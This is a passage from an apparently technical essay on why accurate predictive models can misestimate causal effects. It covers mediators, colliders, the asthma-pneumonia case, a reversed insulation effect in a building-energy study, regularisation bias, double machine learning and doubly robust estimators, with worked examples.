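Zhao and Hastie illustrate a mediator with the Boston housing data. In the raw data, prices are higher farther from the city's employment centres. But when they varied distance in a random forest and held the other features fixed, predicted prices rose close to the centres. They suggest that people will pay to live near the centres if everything else is equal, but that urban crime and other consequences of location lower prices there. A buyer comparing two otherwise similar districts needs the random forest result, although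 the pattern in the raw data is closer to the total effect of location.

Even the estimated direct effect can be wrong if a hidden variable affects both the mediator and the outcome. Cinelli and colleagues show that holding the mediator fixed then creates an association between the changed feature and the hidden variable. Leaving the mediator out would still give the correct total effect.

A missing confounder is harder to notice because the plot doesn't show it. Zhao and Hastie trained three types of model on the Boston data, and the partial dependence plots for all three showed prices barely changing with air pollution until it reaches a certain level, where they drop. Zhao and Hastie don't know whether pollution causes the drop or whether it is due to a confounder missing from the data. The agreement between the models doesn't help much, because all three learned from the same records.

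They conclude that such plots can suggest causal hypotheses but should not replace a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study. People who collect data for prediction seldom check whether it contains all the confounders. *Generalised linear models for prognosis and intervention* (2019) recommends listing the variables that the causal question requires before checking which ones a dataset contains. For example, tumour size probably affects both the decision to give chemotherapy and the risk of a blood clot, so it would confound a comparison of patients with and without chemotherapy even if nobody recorded it.

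### Why timing does not settle which features to include

A common rule is to include only features whose values were fixed before the treatment, which excludes mediators and most colliders. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) gives the same advice for estimating a total effect, but it also recommends using only earlier variables that directly or indirectly cause the treatment or the outcome, because adjusting for some of the others can make the estimate worse.

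Cinelli and colleagues consider whether one person's civic engagement encourages another's. Each person's altruism affects both their own engagement and whether the two become friends. Friendship is therefore a collider, although it forms before the engagement being studied. Comparing only friends can create an association between their levels of engagement even if neither influences the other.

Another harmful kind of early variable affects only the treatment. Suppose that X = Z + U and Y = U + noise, where Z, U and the noise are independent, each has variance 1, and U is unrecorded. X has no effect on Y, but a regression on X alone gives a slope of 0.5 and an R² of 0.25. Adding Z raises R² to 0.5 but doubles the slope to 1, because once Z is known, all the remaining variation in X comes from the confounder U. *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates* (2012)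 therefore warns against choosing variables because they predict the treatment well, and suggests ranking them by their importance for the outcome.

That advice is not safe for variables measured after the treatment, because the best predictor of the outcome may be a collider. Accuracy is more useful once the causal graph has determined which features belong in the model. *Prediction can be safely used as a proxy for explanation* (2022) defends using predictive performance to choose between models that share the same correct causal assumptions but differ, for instance, in the distribution they assume for the outcome. The paper does not extend this to choosing features, and it cites the collider as a case where better prediction comes with a worse explanation.

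### One calibrated predictor, two opposite effects

A model is *calibrated* if its predictions match average outcomes. For example, among patients given a 10% risk of an event, about 10% have it. Doctors and regulators value this property, but *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) shows that a perfectly calibrated model can be compatible with opposite treatment effects.

In their example, X is a patient characteristic with mean 0 and variance 1, A is the dose of a treatment, and higher values of the outcome Y are better:

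A = μ + noise and Y = X + τA + noise.

In one system, past patients received an average dose μ of 1, and the effect τ of a unit of treatment is +1. In the other, both numbers are −1. (The dose A can be negative if it is measured relative to a standard dose.) In both systems, the average outcome for a patient with characteristic x is x + τμ = x + 1, with the same spread around it. A model that doesn't use A as a feature therefore learns f(x) = x + 1 and is perfectly calibrated in both systems, but treatment helps in the first and does equal harm in the second.

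This example is starker than many real cases because it omits past doses, and data on those would distinguish the two systems. Such data would not always be enough, because a system with a confounder and one with a mediator can have identical joint distributions, as in the earlier example.

Nyberg and colleagues also show how such a prediction could mislead a rational doctor. Suppose that the first system is the true one and that the doctor initially expects the treatment to help, but wrongly believes that past patients had an average dose of −1. The model predicts an outcome of 2 for a patient with x = 1. Based on the mistaken average dose, the doctor infers that τ = −1 and withholds a treatment that would have helped, which lowers the patient's expected outcome from 2 to 1. If the developers had disclosed the true average dose, the doctor would have inferred τ = 1 from the same prediction.

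In simulations with 1,000 past patients, a single wrong belief about past treatment was enough to make a simulated doctor's decisions worse than they would have been without the model. But the predictions helped doctors who were wrong only about the treatment's effect, because those doctors could use the predictions to correct their estimate. The simulated doctors update their beliefs by the rules of probability, which real doctors may not do.

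### Predicted outcomes in an experiment

Even when a randomised experiment removes all confounding, researchers can miss an effect if they measure the outcome with a predictor. For example, surveys of household consumption are expensive, so researchers who study cash transfers sometimes predict consumption from mobile phone records. *Prediction decomposition for causal analysis* (Reich, 2026) explains why they may then find no effect, even with an accurate predictor.

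Reich writes the true outcome of person i at time t as

Y<sub>it</sub> = α + μ<sub>i</sub> + γT<sub>it</sub> + ε<sub>it</sub>,

where α is the overall average, μ<sub>i</sub> is a stable difference between people, T<sub>it</sub> is 1 for treated people and 0 for others, γ is the treatment effect and ε<sub>it</sub> is a change over time. The prediction captures some share η of each part:

Ŷ<sub>it</sub> = α + η<sub>μ</sub>μ<sub>i</sub> + η<sub>T</sub>γT<sub>it</sub> + η<sub>ε</sub>ε<sub>it</sub> + noise.

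Comparing the predictions for treated and untreated people then gives an effect of η<sub>T</sub>γ instead of γ. For instance, a model could predict consumption well from neighbourhood wealth. A cash transfer doesn't move anyone to another neighbourhood, so η<sub>T</sub> is zero and the transfer appears to have no effect.

R² on untreated people depends on η<sub>μ</sub> and η<sub>ε</sub> but not on η<sub>T</sub>. In Reich's simulations, the stable differences have a standard deviation of 1,400, the changes over time have a standard deviation of 600, and the true effect is 200. With these values, a model that captures the stable differences perfectly and nothing else has an R² of about 0.84 but estimates an effect of zero.

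Measuring η<sub>T</sub> requires an experiment with real outcomes, and if the experiment is large enough, researchers could usually estimate the effect without a predictor. Reich proposes substituting η<sub>ε</sub>, which researchers can estimate by observing untreated people twice and regressing the change in the predictions on the change in the real outcomes. A low value is a useful warning that the predictions mainly reflect what kind of person someone is.

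A high value is weaker evidence. Reich argues that a model that tracks natural changes is more likely to respond to a treatment, but this is a conjecture, illustrated only with synthetic data. Phone records might track a household's income through the farming year and still not reflect a grant that the household spends on a new roof.

### Asthma and pneumonia

Some models built for practical use have also got effects backwards, including a building-energy model that reversed the effect of insulation. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known medical case, which comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home.

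One of the methods produced readable rules, including one that assigned a lower risk of death to patients with asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But the project needed predictions of how patients would fare if sent home, where asthmatic patients would have been at much higher risk. A hospital that followed the model could have withdrawn the care that produced the low death rate.

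Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset, they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random one who survived.) The team still chose logistic regression for use on patients. The networks had presumably learned the asthma pattern too, and the team could have corrected that, but nobody could tell what other similar patterns they had learned.

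Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate readable model on 46 features from 14,199 patients. It adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features. Its AUC of 0.857 was the best of the five methods they compared, but it also learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared protective too, perhaps because those patients also receive earlier or more intensive care.

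A readable model lets an expert delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. This removes a known danger, but it doesn't estimate how asthmatic patients would fare at home, which is a question about an intervention on their care. Testing doesn't reveal the problem, because hospitals treated the asthmatic patients in the test set the same way as those in the training data. If the original term had improved the predictions, the repaired model would even be less accurate on the test set.

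### Blood-pressure drugs and the two-component remedy

Doctors in many countries use similar models to predict the risk of heart attack and stroke, and patients ask how much a treatment would lower their risk. In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used the records of four million people in the UK to test whether such models can answer this question. Their example is Jane, a hypothetical 65-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140 mmHg.

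An ordinary risk model gave Jane a ten-year risk of 15.32% without blood-pressure drugs and 17.68% with them. Its predictions were well calibrated, with an average error of about 0.1 percentage points. Sperrin and colleagues report that this reversal of the drugs' effect is common. It probably happens partly because doctors prescribe the drugs to people whose risk is already high. The model also includes current blood pressure, and someone with a pressure of 140 on the drugs probably had a higher pressure before taking them.

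A known remedy is to fix the drug coefficient at a causal estimate, for example from randomised trials, and fit the rest of the model around it. Jane's predicted risk is then 17.25% without the drugs and 12.79% with them. But if she takes them and returns three months later with a blood pressure of 120, her predicted risk on treatment falls to 11.05%, because the model counts the benefit twice, once through the drug coefficient and again through her lower blood pressure. Using her blood pressure from before the treatment avoids the double counting, but becomes impractical with many treatments that affect several risk factors.

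Sperrin and colleagues therefore split the model into two components. The first is an ordinary predictive model that estimates the patient's risk at the first visit, assuming that current treatment continues. It can use any feature that improves the prediction, including current medication, since nobody reads its coefficients as effects. The second calculates the consequences of changes since that visit, using causal effects from published studies:

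log hazard = b(risk factors at first visit, current age and other fixed traits) + Σ<sub>j</sub> β<sub>j</sub> × (change in risk factor j).

The hazard is the rate at which heart attacks and strokes occur, b is the first component, and β<sub>j</sub> is the direct effect of blood pressure, cholesterol or body mass index.

For Jane, the first component gives a risk of 16.88%. Each extra mmHg of blood pressure multiplies the hazard by about 1.025, so lowering her blood pressure from 140 to 120 multiplies the hazard by 1.025<sup>−20</sup> ≈ 0.61. Her new risk is 1 − (1 − 0.1688)<sup>0.61</sup>, or about 10.7%. The same method gives 12.64% with statins and 15.20% with a diet that lowers her body mass index by 5. At later visits, the measured changes replace the assumed ones, so the model does not count the benefit twice.

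An earlier version forced the causal effects into a single model and had an average calibration error of about 0.5 percentage points. Splitting the model reduced the error to 0.1 points, the same as for the ordinary risk model, although that model was tested against a different target.

These scores don't show that the treatment effects are right. Nobody observes a patient's outcome under a treatment strategy that the patient didn't follow, so Sperrin and colleagues constructed the missing outcomes using the causal effects they had built into the models. When they used different effects, calibration across the whole population barely changed, probably partly because only about 7% of the people were taking blood-pressure drugs at the first visit.

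The remedy therefore works only if the causal graph is correct, the published effects apply to the patients in question, and two treatments that change a risk factor by the same amount have the same effect through it. Sperrin and colleagues also tried a check that doesn't use the published effects. They reweighted people who had kept to one treatment strategy to represent the whole population. The two-component model appeared miscalibrated, but the weights were so uneven that the result depended on a small fraction of the records. When they used the same assumptions to estimate the treatment effects from the records, the effects came out reversed, which they attribute to confounders that remained after adjustment.

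## A building-energy model that reversed the effect of insulation

The building-energy case comes from *Using causal inference to avoid fallouts in data-driven parametric analysis*, the study by Chen and colleagues that also supplied the ranges for the area and volume example. They trained models on simulated offices and used them to predict how insulation would change a real building's heating demand. Some of the predictions showed demand rising with better insulation, even when the model had an R² of 0.94. The published tables show that R² could not have revealed this error, but they also cast doubt on the study's explanation.

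### The simulated offices and the test building

Chen and colleagues ran 918 variations of a template for an H-shaped office building through EnergyPlus, a simulator based on physical equations. The outcome, annual heating energy use per square metre of floor area, ranged from 14.6 to 327.1 kWh.

The insulation followed one of three standards, from least to most strict: the 2020 German Energy Act for Buildings, a net-zero standard or the Passive House standard. Each square metre of outside wall let through 0.21, 0.18 or 0.15 watts of heat, respectively, per degree of temperature difference. The heating system was a boiler, an air-source heat pump or district heating. Another 13 numerical features described the building's shape, windows and use. One of these, *construction area*, is the percentage of the floor area taken up by walls, columns and other structural parts. Better insulation tends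 to raise it by making the outside walls thicker.

They trained four types of model: a decision tree, a support vector machine (which predicts from how similar a new case is to the training cases), a neural network and NGBoost (a set of boosted trees that also gives an uncertainty range). To measure accuracy, they split the data into five parts and tested the models on each part after training them on the other four.

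The real building was Building.Lab in Regensburg, Germany, which has four storeys above ground and contains offices, seminar rooms and housing. Chen and colleagues entered its features into each model and varied only the insulation standard and the heating system, which gave nine combinations. They list the building's actual heating use as unknown, so there was no measurement to compare the predictions with. They judged the predictions by engineering knowledge and by agreement with the predictions of the models that had all the features.

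### Three sets of features

When given all the features, the models ranked the options as an engineer would expect. Heating use fell with each better standard and was lowest with the heat pump and highest with the boiler.

Chen and colleagues then kept only the features that architects and engineers usually consider when they assess energy performance: heating setpoint, air change rate, occupancy, volume, floor area and the share of windows in each façade, plus the heating system and insulation standard being compared. This left out orientation, number of floors, floor height and construction area. The models still ranked the heating systems correctly, but within each heating system, the differences between insulation standards almost disappeared or reversed. The neural network also showed the reversal. A designer who trusted these predictions might spend less on insulation and expect no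 increase in heating use.

When Chen and colleagues added construction area back to the selected features, the correct order returned.

| Model | R², all features | R², selected features | R², selected features plus construction area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Support vector machine | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Neural network | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| NGBoost | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

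R² barely reflected these changes. The support vector machine had the same score with all features as with the selected ones, and the decision tree's score stayed the same when including construction area corrected the trend. Other error measures were little better at revealing the changes. The neural network's average percentage error, for example, was the same with either set of features. But NGBoost's uncertainty ranges became much wider with the selected features, which might have made a careful user suspicious.

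### How little a reversed effect costs

The tables make it possible to calculate how much a reversed insulation effect would lower R². (Chen and colleagues do not report this calculation.) The average heating use was 90.8 kWh under the German Energy Act, 85.1 under the net-zero standard and 78.0 under Passive House. Across all buildings, the mean was 84.6 and the standard deviation 50.1. If the three groups are equally large, the variance between their averages is

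[(90.8 − 84.6)² + (85.1 − 84.6)² + (78.0 − 84.6)²] / 3 ≈ 27.4.

The total variance is 50.1² ≈ 2,510, so insulation explains about 1.1% of it. A model that ignored insulation but was otherwise perfect would have an R² of 0.989.

If a model exactly reverses the effect, it shifts heating use by −t where insulation truly shifts it by t, an error of 2t. The squared error is 4t², four times the squared error from ignoring insulation, or about 4.4% of the variance. An otherwise perfect model would have an R² of about 0.956, which is higher than three of the four models achieved with every feature available.

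These figures are approximate. The published standard deviations of the three groups (56.5, 49.0 and 45.1) don't quite fit groups of equal size. With the unequal sizes that would fit them, the loss in explained variance from a reversal falls to about 3.2%. But the spread shrinks as insulation improves, which suggests that insulation lowers heating use by a percentage rather than a fixed amount. In that case the loss is about 5.9%, and R² is about 0.94.

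The heating system matters far more than insulation. Average heating use was 45.4 kWh with heat pumps, 106.3 with district heating and 143.0 with boilers, and by a similar calculation, the choice of system accounts for about two-thirds of the variance. A model can therefore get a high R² mostly by learning which buildings have boilers. Insulation explains so little partly because all three standards are modern. The simulated offices also replace their air four to six times an hour, and insulation does not reduce the heat lost that way.

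### The authors' causal explanation

Chen and colleagues attribute the reversal to hidden causal relationships between the features. They ran an algorithm called greedy equivalence search, which looks for the causal graphs that best fit a dataset, and corrected two details by hand. In the resulting graph, construction area depends on both insulation and floor area. They argue that leaving construction area out of the model blocks it, which closes the path

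insulation → construction area → heating use

and opens a biasing path,

insulation → floor area → volume → heating use.

This confuses leaving a variable out of a model with conditioning on it. Under Cinelli and colleagues' rules, leaving out construction area does not bias the estimate of insulation's total effect, whether construction area is a mediator or a collider. Also, every arrow on the supposed biasing path leads from insulation toward the outcome. If those arrows were right, the path would be part of insulation's effect, not a source of bias.

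Chen and colleagues also describe the problem as one of sampling. Without construction area, they write, the model samples through the feature's possible range and so cancels the changes that insulation brings about. But a predictor does not draw missing features independently. With s for the insulation standard, r for the selected features and c for construction area, the ideal prediction is

E[Y | s, r] = Σ<sub>c</sub> E[Y | s, r, c] P(c | s, r).

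The weights P(c | s, r) depend on the standard, so a well-insulated building is averaged over the construction areas that well-insulated buildings have, and the effect of construction area does not cancel when standards are compared. The repaired model is less realistic in this respect, since it keeps construction area at 6% while the insulation changes.

The group averages point to the same conclusion. They fall from 90.8 to 85.1 to 78.0 with no adjustment for anything, so leaving out construction area does not by itself reverse the effect. In a simulation, the researchers set the insulation standard themselves. If they set it without regard to the other features, and none of the selected features responds to it, then

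E[Y | s, r] = E[Y(s) | r],

where Y(s) is the heating use a building would have under standard s. If better insulation lowers heating use in every simulated building, the right-hand side falls with each better standard, whatever the values in r. With unlimited data, the best predictor based on the selected features would then rank the standards correctly for every type of building the data cover. The reversal must come from somewhere else, such as estimation from a limited sample, a query outside the data, or an accidental link between insulation and the missing features.

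In a clearer case of causal reversal in building science, the reversal comes instead from adding a feature. In *Stop adjusting for anything*, Pan, Favero and colleagues (2026) advise researchers to choose adjustment variables from a causal graph. (Sun is an author of both papers.) The *Simulation example* in their online notebook has 5,000 cases. Opening the window shading by one unit directly lowers perceived warmth by 0.7, but it also raises daylight by 1.5 units, and each unit of daylight raises perceived warmth by 0.8. The total effect on perceived warmth is −0.7 + 1.5 × 0.8 = +0.5.

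A regression on shading alone gives a coefficient of 0.51, with an R² of 0.40. Adding daylight, a mediator, raises R² to 0.62 and changes the coefficient to −0.70, the direct effect. Adding visual comfort, an effect of daylight, instead of daylight itself removes only part of the indirect effect and gives −0.52. In the insulation study, adding the suspected mediator restored the correct sign.

Chen and colleagues also suggest leaving out floor area and volume along with construction area. This remedy would have tested their explanation, but they report no results for it. They did find the correct order with a small set of inputs (construction area, floor height and volume), but this is little evidence for or against the supposed path, since volume divided by floor height gives the floor area.

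The paper appeared in the journal *Developments in the Built Environment* in March 2024. In the preprint's abstract, Chen and colleagues wrote that they "proved the necessity of causal analysis". In the published abstract, they say instead that they demonstrate how it improves modelling, which better suits a single case study. They kept the advice to take special care with colliders when selecting features, although the insulation result does not show a collider causing harm. In *From 'What-is' to 'What-if' in Human-Factor Analysis* (2025), Chen, Sun and colleagues repeat the general warning about confounders and colliders for studies of how people experience buildings.

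### A small effect in a thinly covered region

A simpler explanation is that the models had too little information about insulation in buildings like Building.Lab. The difference between the worst and best insulation standards is only 12.8 kWh. With the selected features, the typical error is about 12 kWh for the neural network (R² of 0.94) and about 22 kWh for the decision tree (R² of 0.81). Errors that are the same under all three standards cancel out in a comparison, but a flexible model's errors can also differ between standards.

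The sample is large enough to show the average effect. If the 918 buildings were independent draws divided equally among the standards, the 12.8 kWh difference would have a standard error of about 4 kWh, even before adjusting for the heating system. But the designers wanted the effect for one building near the edge of the data. Its floor area and volume are both less than 2% of the way up their ranges, and its air change rate is exactly at the minimum. If floor areas were spread evenly over the range, only about 17 of the 918 buildings would be as small as this one, or about two for each combination of standard and heating system. Small buildings may have been more common, but Chen and colleagues do not publish the distribution.

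The range check could not detect unusual combinations of features, and Building.Lab may have an unusually small floor area for its number of floors. The simulated buildings had between one and ten floors. If every floor plan could occur with every number of floors, the published floor areas (1,300 to 36,000 m²) imply floor plans of 1,300 to 3,600 m², so a four-storey building would have at least 5,200 m². Building.Lab has four storeys and 1,956 m², which would put it far outside the joint distribution. Without the number of floors as a feature, the models would also treat it like a single-storey building, which loses heat through much more roof and ground floor for its size.

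However, extrapolation alone can't explain why the models failed only with the selected features. The building was at least as unusual when the models had all the features, yet the models ranked the standards correctly.

The convex hull of the training data doesn't fully explain the bad predictions either. *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz, 2020) cites a theorem that the number of random points whose convex hull fills most of a d-dimensional cube grows roughly as 2.14<sup>d</sup>. That is about 20,000 points for the 13 numerical features and about 940 for the nine selected ones. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because the theorem concerns large d. By this measure, 918 buildings cover the selected features better than the full set, yet the predictions made with the selected features were worse.

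Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue that being outside the hull is a poor guide to accuracy. Chen and colleagues cite their paper, *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, for their definition. Balestriero and colleagues used features computed from images by neural networks and random projections, and counted how many test images fell inside the training hull. The share was 81% to 95% with ten features and at most 22% with thirty, although image classifiers work well on such data.

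The neural network's scores suggest that it probably got the insulation effect roughly right for most buildings and wrong for those resembling the test building. Its R² fell only from 0.96 to 0.94 without the four features. Reversing the effect for all the simulated buildings would have lowered R² by about 0.04, so the network would have had to become more accurate in other ways with less information.

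An earlier study of Building.Lab also suggests that a model can rank the standards correctly without construction area. In *Integrated data-driven and knowledge-based performance evaluation for machine assistance in building design*, Chen, Saluz and colleagues simulated all 1,152 combinations of a few design choices and trained NGBoost on the results. Construction area was not among the listed inputs. The model had an R² of 0.9986 and predicted lower heating demand with each better standard. But the comparison is imperfect, because all the buildings had four floors and the same heating system, which made insulation one of the strongest influences on heating demand. The model also seems to have used the area of the internal walls, which may carry some of the same information as construction area.

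The agreement between the four models is harder to explain by chance. They work in different ways, and all of them recovered when construction area was restored as an input. Still, they were all trained on the same 918 buildings, so an accidental pattern among a few small buildings could have skewed all their predictions. Construction area could have corrected such a pattern without playing the causal role that Chen and colleagues give it. It depends on how much wall a building has for its floor area, so it may have helped the models distinguish compact buildings from sprawling ones, which they could no longer do once the number of floors was removed.

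The published results cannot distinguish between these possibilities. They come from one dataset and one test building, and training was not repeated to measure how much the predictions vary by chance. Restoring the number of floors as an input, instead of construction area, would show whether the models needed only more information about the building's shape. Comparing the predicted effect of insulation across all 918 buildings would show whether the reversal was confined to small ones. Since the training data came from a simulator, nine more simulator runs using Building.Lab's own features would have given the simulator's result for every combination of insulation and heating.

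## Errors that remain when the right variables are measured

The insulation models probably got a small effect wrong because they had too little information about it. An analyst can make the same kind of error even after measuring every confounder and collecting cases for every combination of values that matters. Machine-learning methods accept some bias in return for less variance. This usually improves predictions, but it can distort the estimate of an effect.

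### How shrinkage creates a false effect

Many methods use *regularisation*, which pulls a model's coefficients towards zero, or its predictions towards the average, so that they vary less from sample to sample. Suppose that C is a measured confounder with variance 1 and that

X = C + noise and Y = C,

where the noise also has variance 1. X has no effect on Y, so a correct model gives C a coefficient of 1 and X a coefficient of 0.

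Now suppose that regularisation shrinks C's coefficient to 0.8, which leaves 0.2C of the outcome unexplained. X is correlated with C and can stand in for some of the missing part. If the analyst fits X to what is left, its coefficient is

Cov(X, 0.2C) / Var(X) = 0.2/2 = 0.1.

The model now predicts 0.8C + 0.1X, so raising X by 1 appears to raise Y by 0.1. But the mean squared error has risen only from 0 to 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and R² has fallen only from 1 to 0.98.

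As predictions become more accurate, this kind of bias shrinks more slowly than the mean squared error. If the coefficient of C is 1 − s, the false effect is s/2 and the mean squared error is s²/2. Reducing the mean squared error by a factor of 100, from 0.02 to 0.0002, therefore reduces the false effect only by a factor of 10, from 0.1 to 0.01.

Regularisation can also weaken a real effect, because the treatment is only one of a predictor's many inputs and may get too little weight. Mourao, Hajage and colleagues (2026), in *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, simulated patients from two sets of medical records, with every confounder measured. They used TabPFN, the pre-trained network for tables, to predict each patient's outcome with and without treatment, then averaged the differences, as partial dependence does. With 1,000 patients, the estimates missed a true effect of 6.2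 percentage points by 2.6 points on average, and one of 10.1 points by 3.6. Training separate models for treated and untreated patients, so that the network could not give the treatment too little weight, reduced these errors to 1.2 and 1.1 points.

A larger sample does not necessarily make confidence intervals more trustworthy. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016) explain in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* that the bias from regularisation typically shrinks more slowly than the standard error, which falls in proportion to 1/√n for n cases. The intervals therefore narrow faster than their centres approach the true effect.

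### Double machine learning

Chernozhukov and colleagues proposed *double machine learning* to reduce this bias. In its simplest form, it assumes that

Y = τX + g(C) + noise and X = m(C) + noise,

where C now stands for all the background variables and τ is the effect of X. The functions of C that an analyst has to estimate on the way to τ are called *nuisance functions*. The method works as follows:

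1. Divide the cases at random into, say, five folds.
2. For each fold, use the other four to train one model that predicts the treatment X from C and another that predicts the outcome Y from C.
3. Subtract the predictions from the recorded values in the fold that the models have not seen. This gives each case a treatment residual and an outcome residual.
4. Regress the outcome residuals on the treatment residuals across all cases. The slope is the estimate of τ.

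For window area, a positive treatment residual would mean that a building has larger windows than predicted from its size, age and use. The last step is to check whether such buildings also use more energy than predicted from their background variables.

In the shrinkage example, suppose that both models are equally bad and predict 0.8C. The treatment residual is then 0.2C + noise and the outcome residual is 0.2C, so the slope is

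(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2² + 1) ≈ 0.038,

compared with 0.1 before. If both models predict 0.9C, the false effect falls to about 0.01. Halving the errors has reduced it to roughly a quarter, because the two errors multiply each other. If the treatment model is exactly right, the false effect disappears even though the outcome model is still wrong.

Multiplying the two residuals gives products of noise with noise, error with noise, and error with error. Noise is unrelated to the background variables, so the products of error with noise average to zero, and only the products of two errors cause bias. If each model's typical error falls faster than n<sup>−1/4</sup>, the product of the two errors falls faster than n<sup>−1/2</sup> and becomes negligible compared with the standard error. Statisticians call this insensitivity to small errors *Neyman orthogonality*.

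The argument fails if a model was trained on the case it is predicting. A flexible model can fit part of the noise in its training cases, so its errors on those cases are related to the noise. Chernozhukov and colleagues constructed an extremely accurate model that still gave a badly biased estimate of the effect when they trained it and calculated residuals on the same cases. Splitting the sample removed the bias. Rotating through the folds, as in the steps above, is called *cross-fitting* and lets every case contribute to the final estimate.

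Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, stress that the method cannot replace the assumptions that link the data to an effect. For example, it doesn't remove bias from an unmeasured confounder. The choice of learning algorithm can also affect the estimate. They re-examined a study of how pay affects the time it takes to fill jobs on an online platform, where the background variables include the text of the job advertisements. Different reasonable algorithms gave substantially different estimates.

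### Doubly robust estimators

For a yes-or-no treatment, analysts often combine an outcome model with a model of the *propensity score*, the probability that a case with given background variables receives the treatment. Let μ<sub>1</sub> and μ<sub>0</sub> be the predicted outcomes with and without treatment, and π the predicted propensity score. The estimated average effect is the average over all cases of

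μ<sub>1</sub>(C) − μ<sub>0</sub>(C) + [(X − π(C)) / (π(C)(1 − π(C)))] × (Y − μ<sub>X</sub>(C)).

The first two terms are the usual difference between predictions. The last term corrects this difference using the outcome model's errors on the recorded cases, with more weight on cases whose treatment was unlikely.

This estimator is *doubly robust*, meaning that with enough data it approaches the true effect if either model does. Suppose that patients of a certain kind have an average outcome of 10 under treatment, but the outcome model predicts 8. Half of them receive the treatment. If the propensity model correctly gives 0.5, the estimate of their treated outcome is

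8 + (0.5/0.5) × (10 − 8) = 10,

and the correction removes the whole error. If the propensity model gives 0.4, the estimate is 8 + (0.5/0.4) × 2 = 10.5. The remaining error is again a product, the outcome error of 2 times the relative propensity error of 0.1/0.4. And if the outcome model is right, there is nothing to correct on average, so the propensity model can give any value between 0 and 1.

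Dividing by π is also a weakness, because a propensity model that wrongly gave 0.05 would turn the prediction of 8 into an estimate of 28. This formula is called *augmented inverse probability weighting*. A related method, *targeted minimum loss-based estimation* (TMLE), uses the propensity scores to adjust the outcome predictions before averaging them.

### The best predictor with unreliable intervals

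Double machine learning depends on two predictions. *When Prediction Error Is Not Enough* (Cao, 2026) tests whether to choose the models that predict best, using simulations with ten background variables and a true effect of 1. Each of the 500 repetitions used 1,000 cases to estimate the effect and another 10,000 to measure how far each model's predictions were from the true nuisance functions.

Cao compared four versions of the residual method. The first three used ordinary linear regression, a *generalised additive model* (which adds up a separate smooth curve for each variable) and boosted trees, respectively, without cross-fitting. The fourth used the same boosted trees with cross-fitting. *Coverage* is the share of 95% confidence intervals that contain the true effect, so it should be about 95%.

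| Method | Squared error, treatment | Squared error, outcome | Bias of the effect | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.121 | 0.846 | +0.107 | 19% |
| Additive model | 0.094 | 0.331 | +0.058 | 55% |
| Boosted trees | 0.169 | 0.412 | −0.012 | 88% |
| Boosted trees, cross-fitted | 0.191 | 0.470 | −0.006 | 93% |

The additive model predicted both functions best, yet its intervals missed the true effect almost half the time. They were the right width for the variation between samples, but a bias of 1.8 times the standard error shifted them away from the true effect. If the bias stayed the same, using four times as many cases would halve the standard error, and the intervals would contain the true effect only about 5% of the time.

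The cross-fitted trees predicted worse than the ordinary ones because each model had only 800 training cases instead of 1,000. They still gave a better estimate of the effect, because no case's residuals came from a model trained on that case. Their confidence intervals contained the true effect slightly less often than they should have, mainly because the estimated standard errors were about 10% too small.

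### Aligned errors

The additive model failed because it lacked a term for C<sub>4</sub>C<sub>5</sub>, the product of two background variables. In Cao's simulation, this product raises both the treatment and the outcome, and a sum of separate curves can't fully represent it. When C<sub>4</sub>C<sub>5</sub> is high, both tend to exceed their predictions. Regressing the outcome residuals on the treatment residuals then counts this shared error as an effect of the treatment.

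With δ<sub>m</sub> and δ<sub>h</sub> for the errors in the treatment and outcome predictions, and V for the variance of the treatment that the background variables leave unexplained, Cao's formula for the bias is

(E[δ<sub>m</sub>δ<sub>h</sub>] − τE[δ<sub>m</sub>²]) / (V + E[δ<sub>m</sub>²]).

The subtraction in the numerator removes a part of the overlap that does not bias the slope. If the treatment prediction is too low by some amount and the outcome prediction is too low by exactly τ times that amount, the residuals still have the right slope.

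For the additive model, the average product of the errors was 0.163, which gives a bias of (0.163 − 0.094)/1.094 ≈ 0.063, close to the 0.058 that Cao observed. For the cross-fitted trees, the average product was larger, at 0.186, but the harmless part was 0.191, so almost no bias remained. This may be partly due to the functions that Cao chose, in which another variable, C<sub>2</sub>, raises the treatment but directly lowers the outcome. Errors in modelling C<sub>2</sub> could therefore offset errors in modelling C<sub>4</sub>C<sub>5</sub>.

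The average product of the two prediction errors can't exceed the square root of the product of their mean squared errors. This limit is about 0.18 for the additive model and 0.30 for the cross-fitted trees. The additive model came within about 8% of its limit, while the trees reached only 62% of theirs. An analyst with real data could estimate the limit but not how close the average product comes to it, because that depends on the true functions.

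### Foundation models as nuisance learners

*Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues, November 2026) is more favourable to good predictors. It used two tabular foundation models, TabPFN and Mitra, to estimate nuisance functions. Developers train such a model once on a very large number of synthetic tables, and it can then make predictions from a user's new table without further training.

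In the first set of simulations, four confounders influenced a yes-or-no treatment and a numerical outcome. In the simple scenario, the models received the confounders themselves, and ordinary regressions had the correct form. In the complex scenario, the models received only non-linear distortions of the confounders. The table shows some of the results for TMLE with cross-fitting on 1,200 cases, with bias as a percentage of the true effect.

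| Nuisance learner | Bias, simple | Coverage, simple | Bias, complex | Coverage, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 0.9% | 98% | 6.0% | 93% |
| Mitra | 1.1% | 96% | 3.2% | 94% |
| Flexible ensemble | 1.2% | 95% | 12.2% | 69% |
| Random forest | 8.6% | 84% | 18.9% | 47% |
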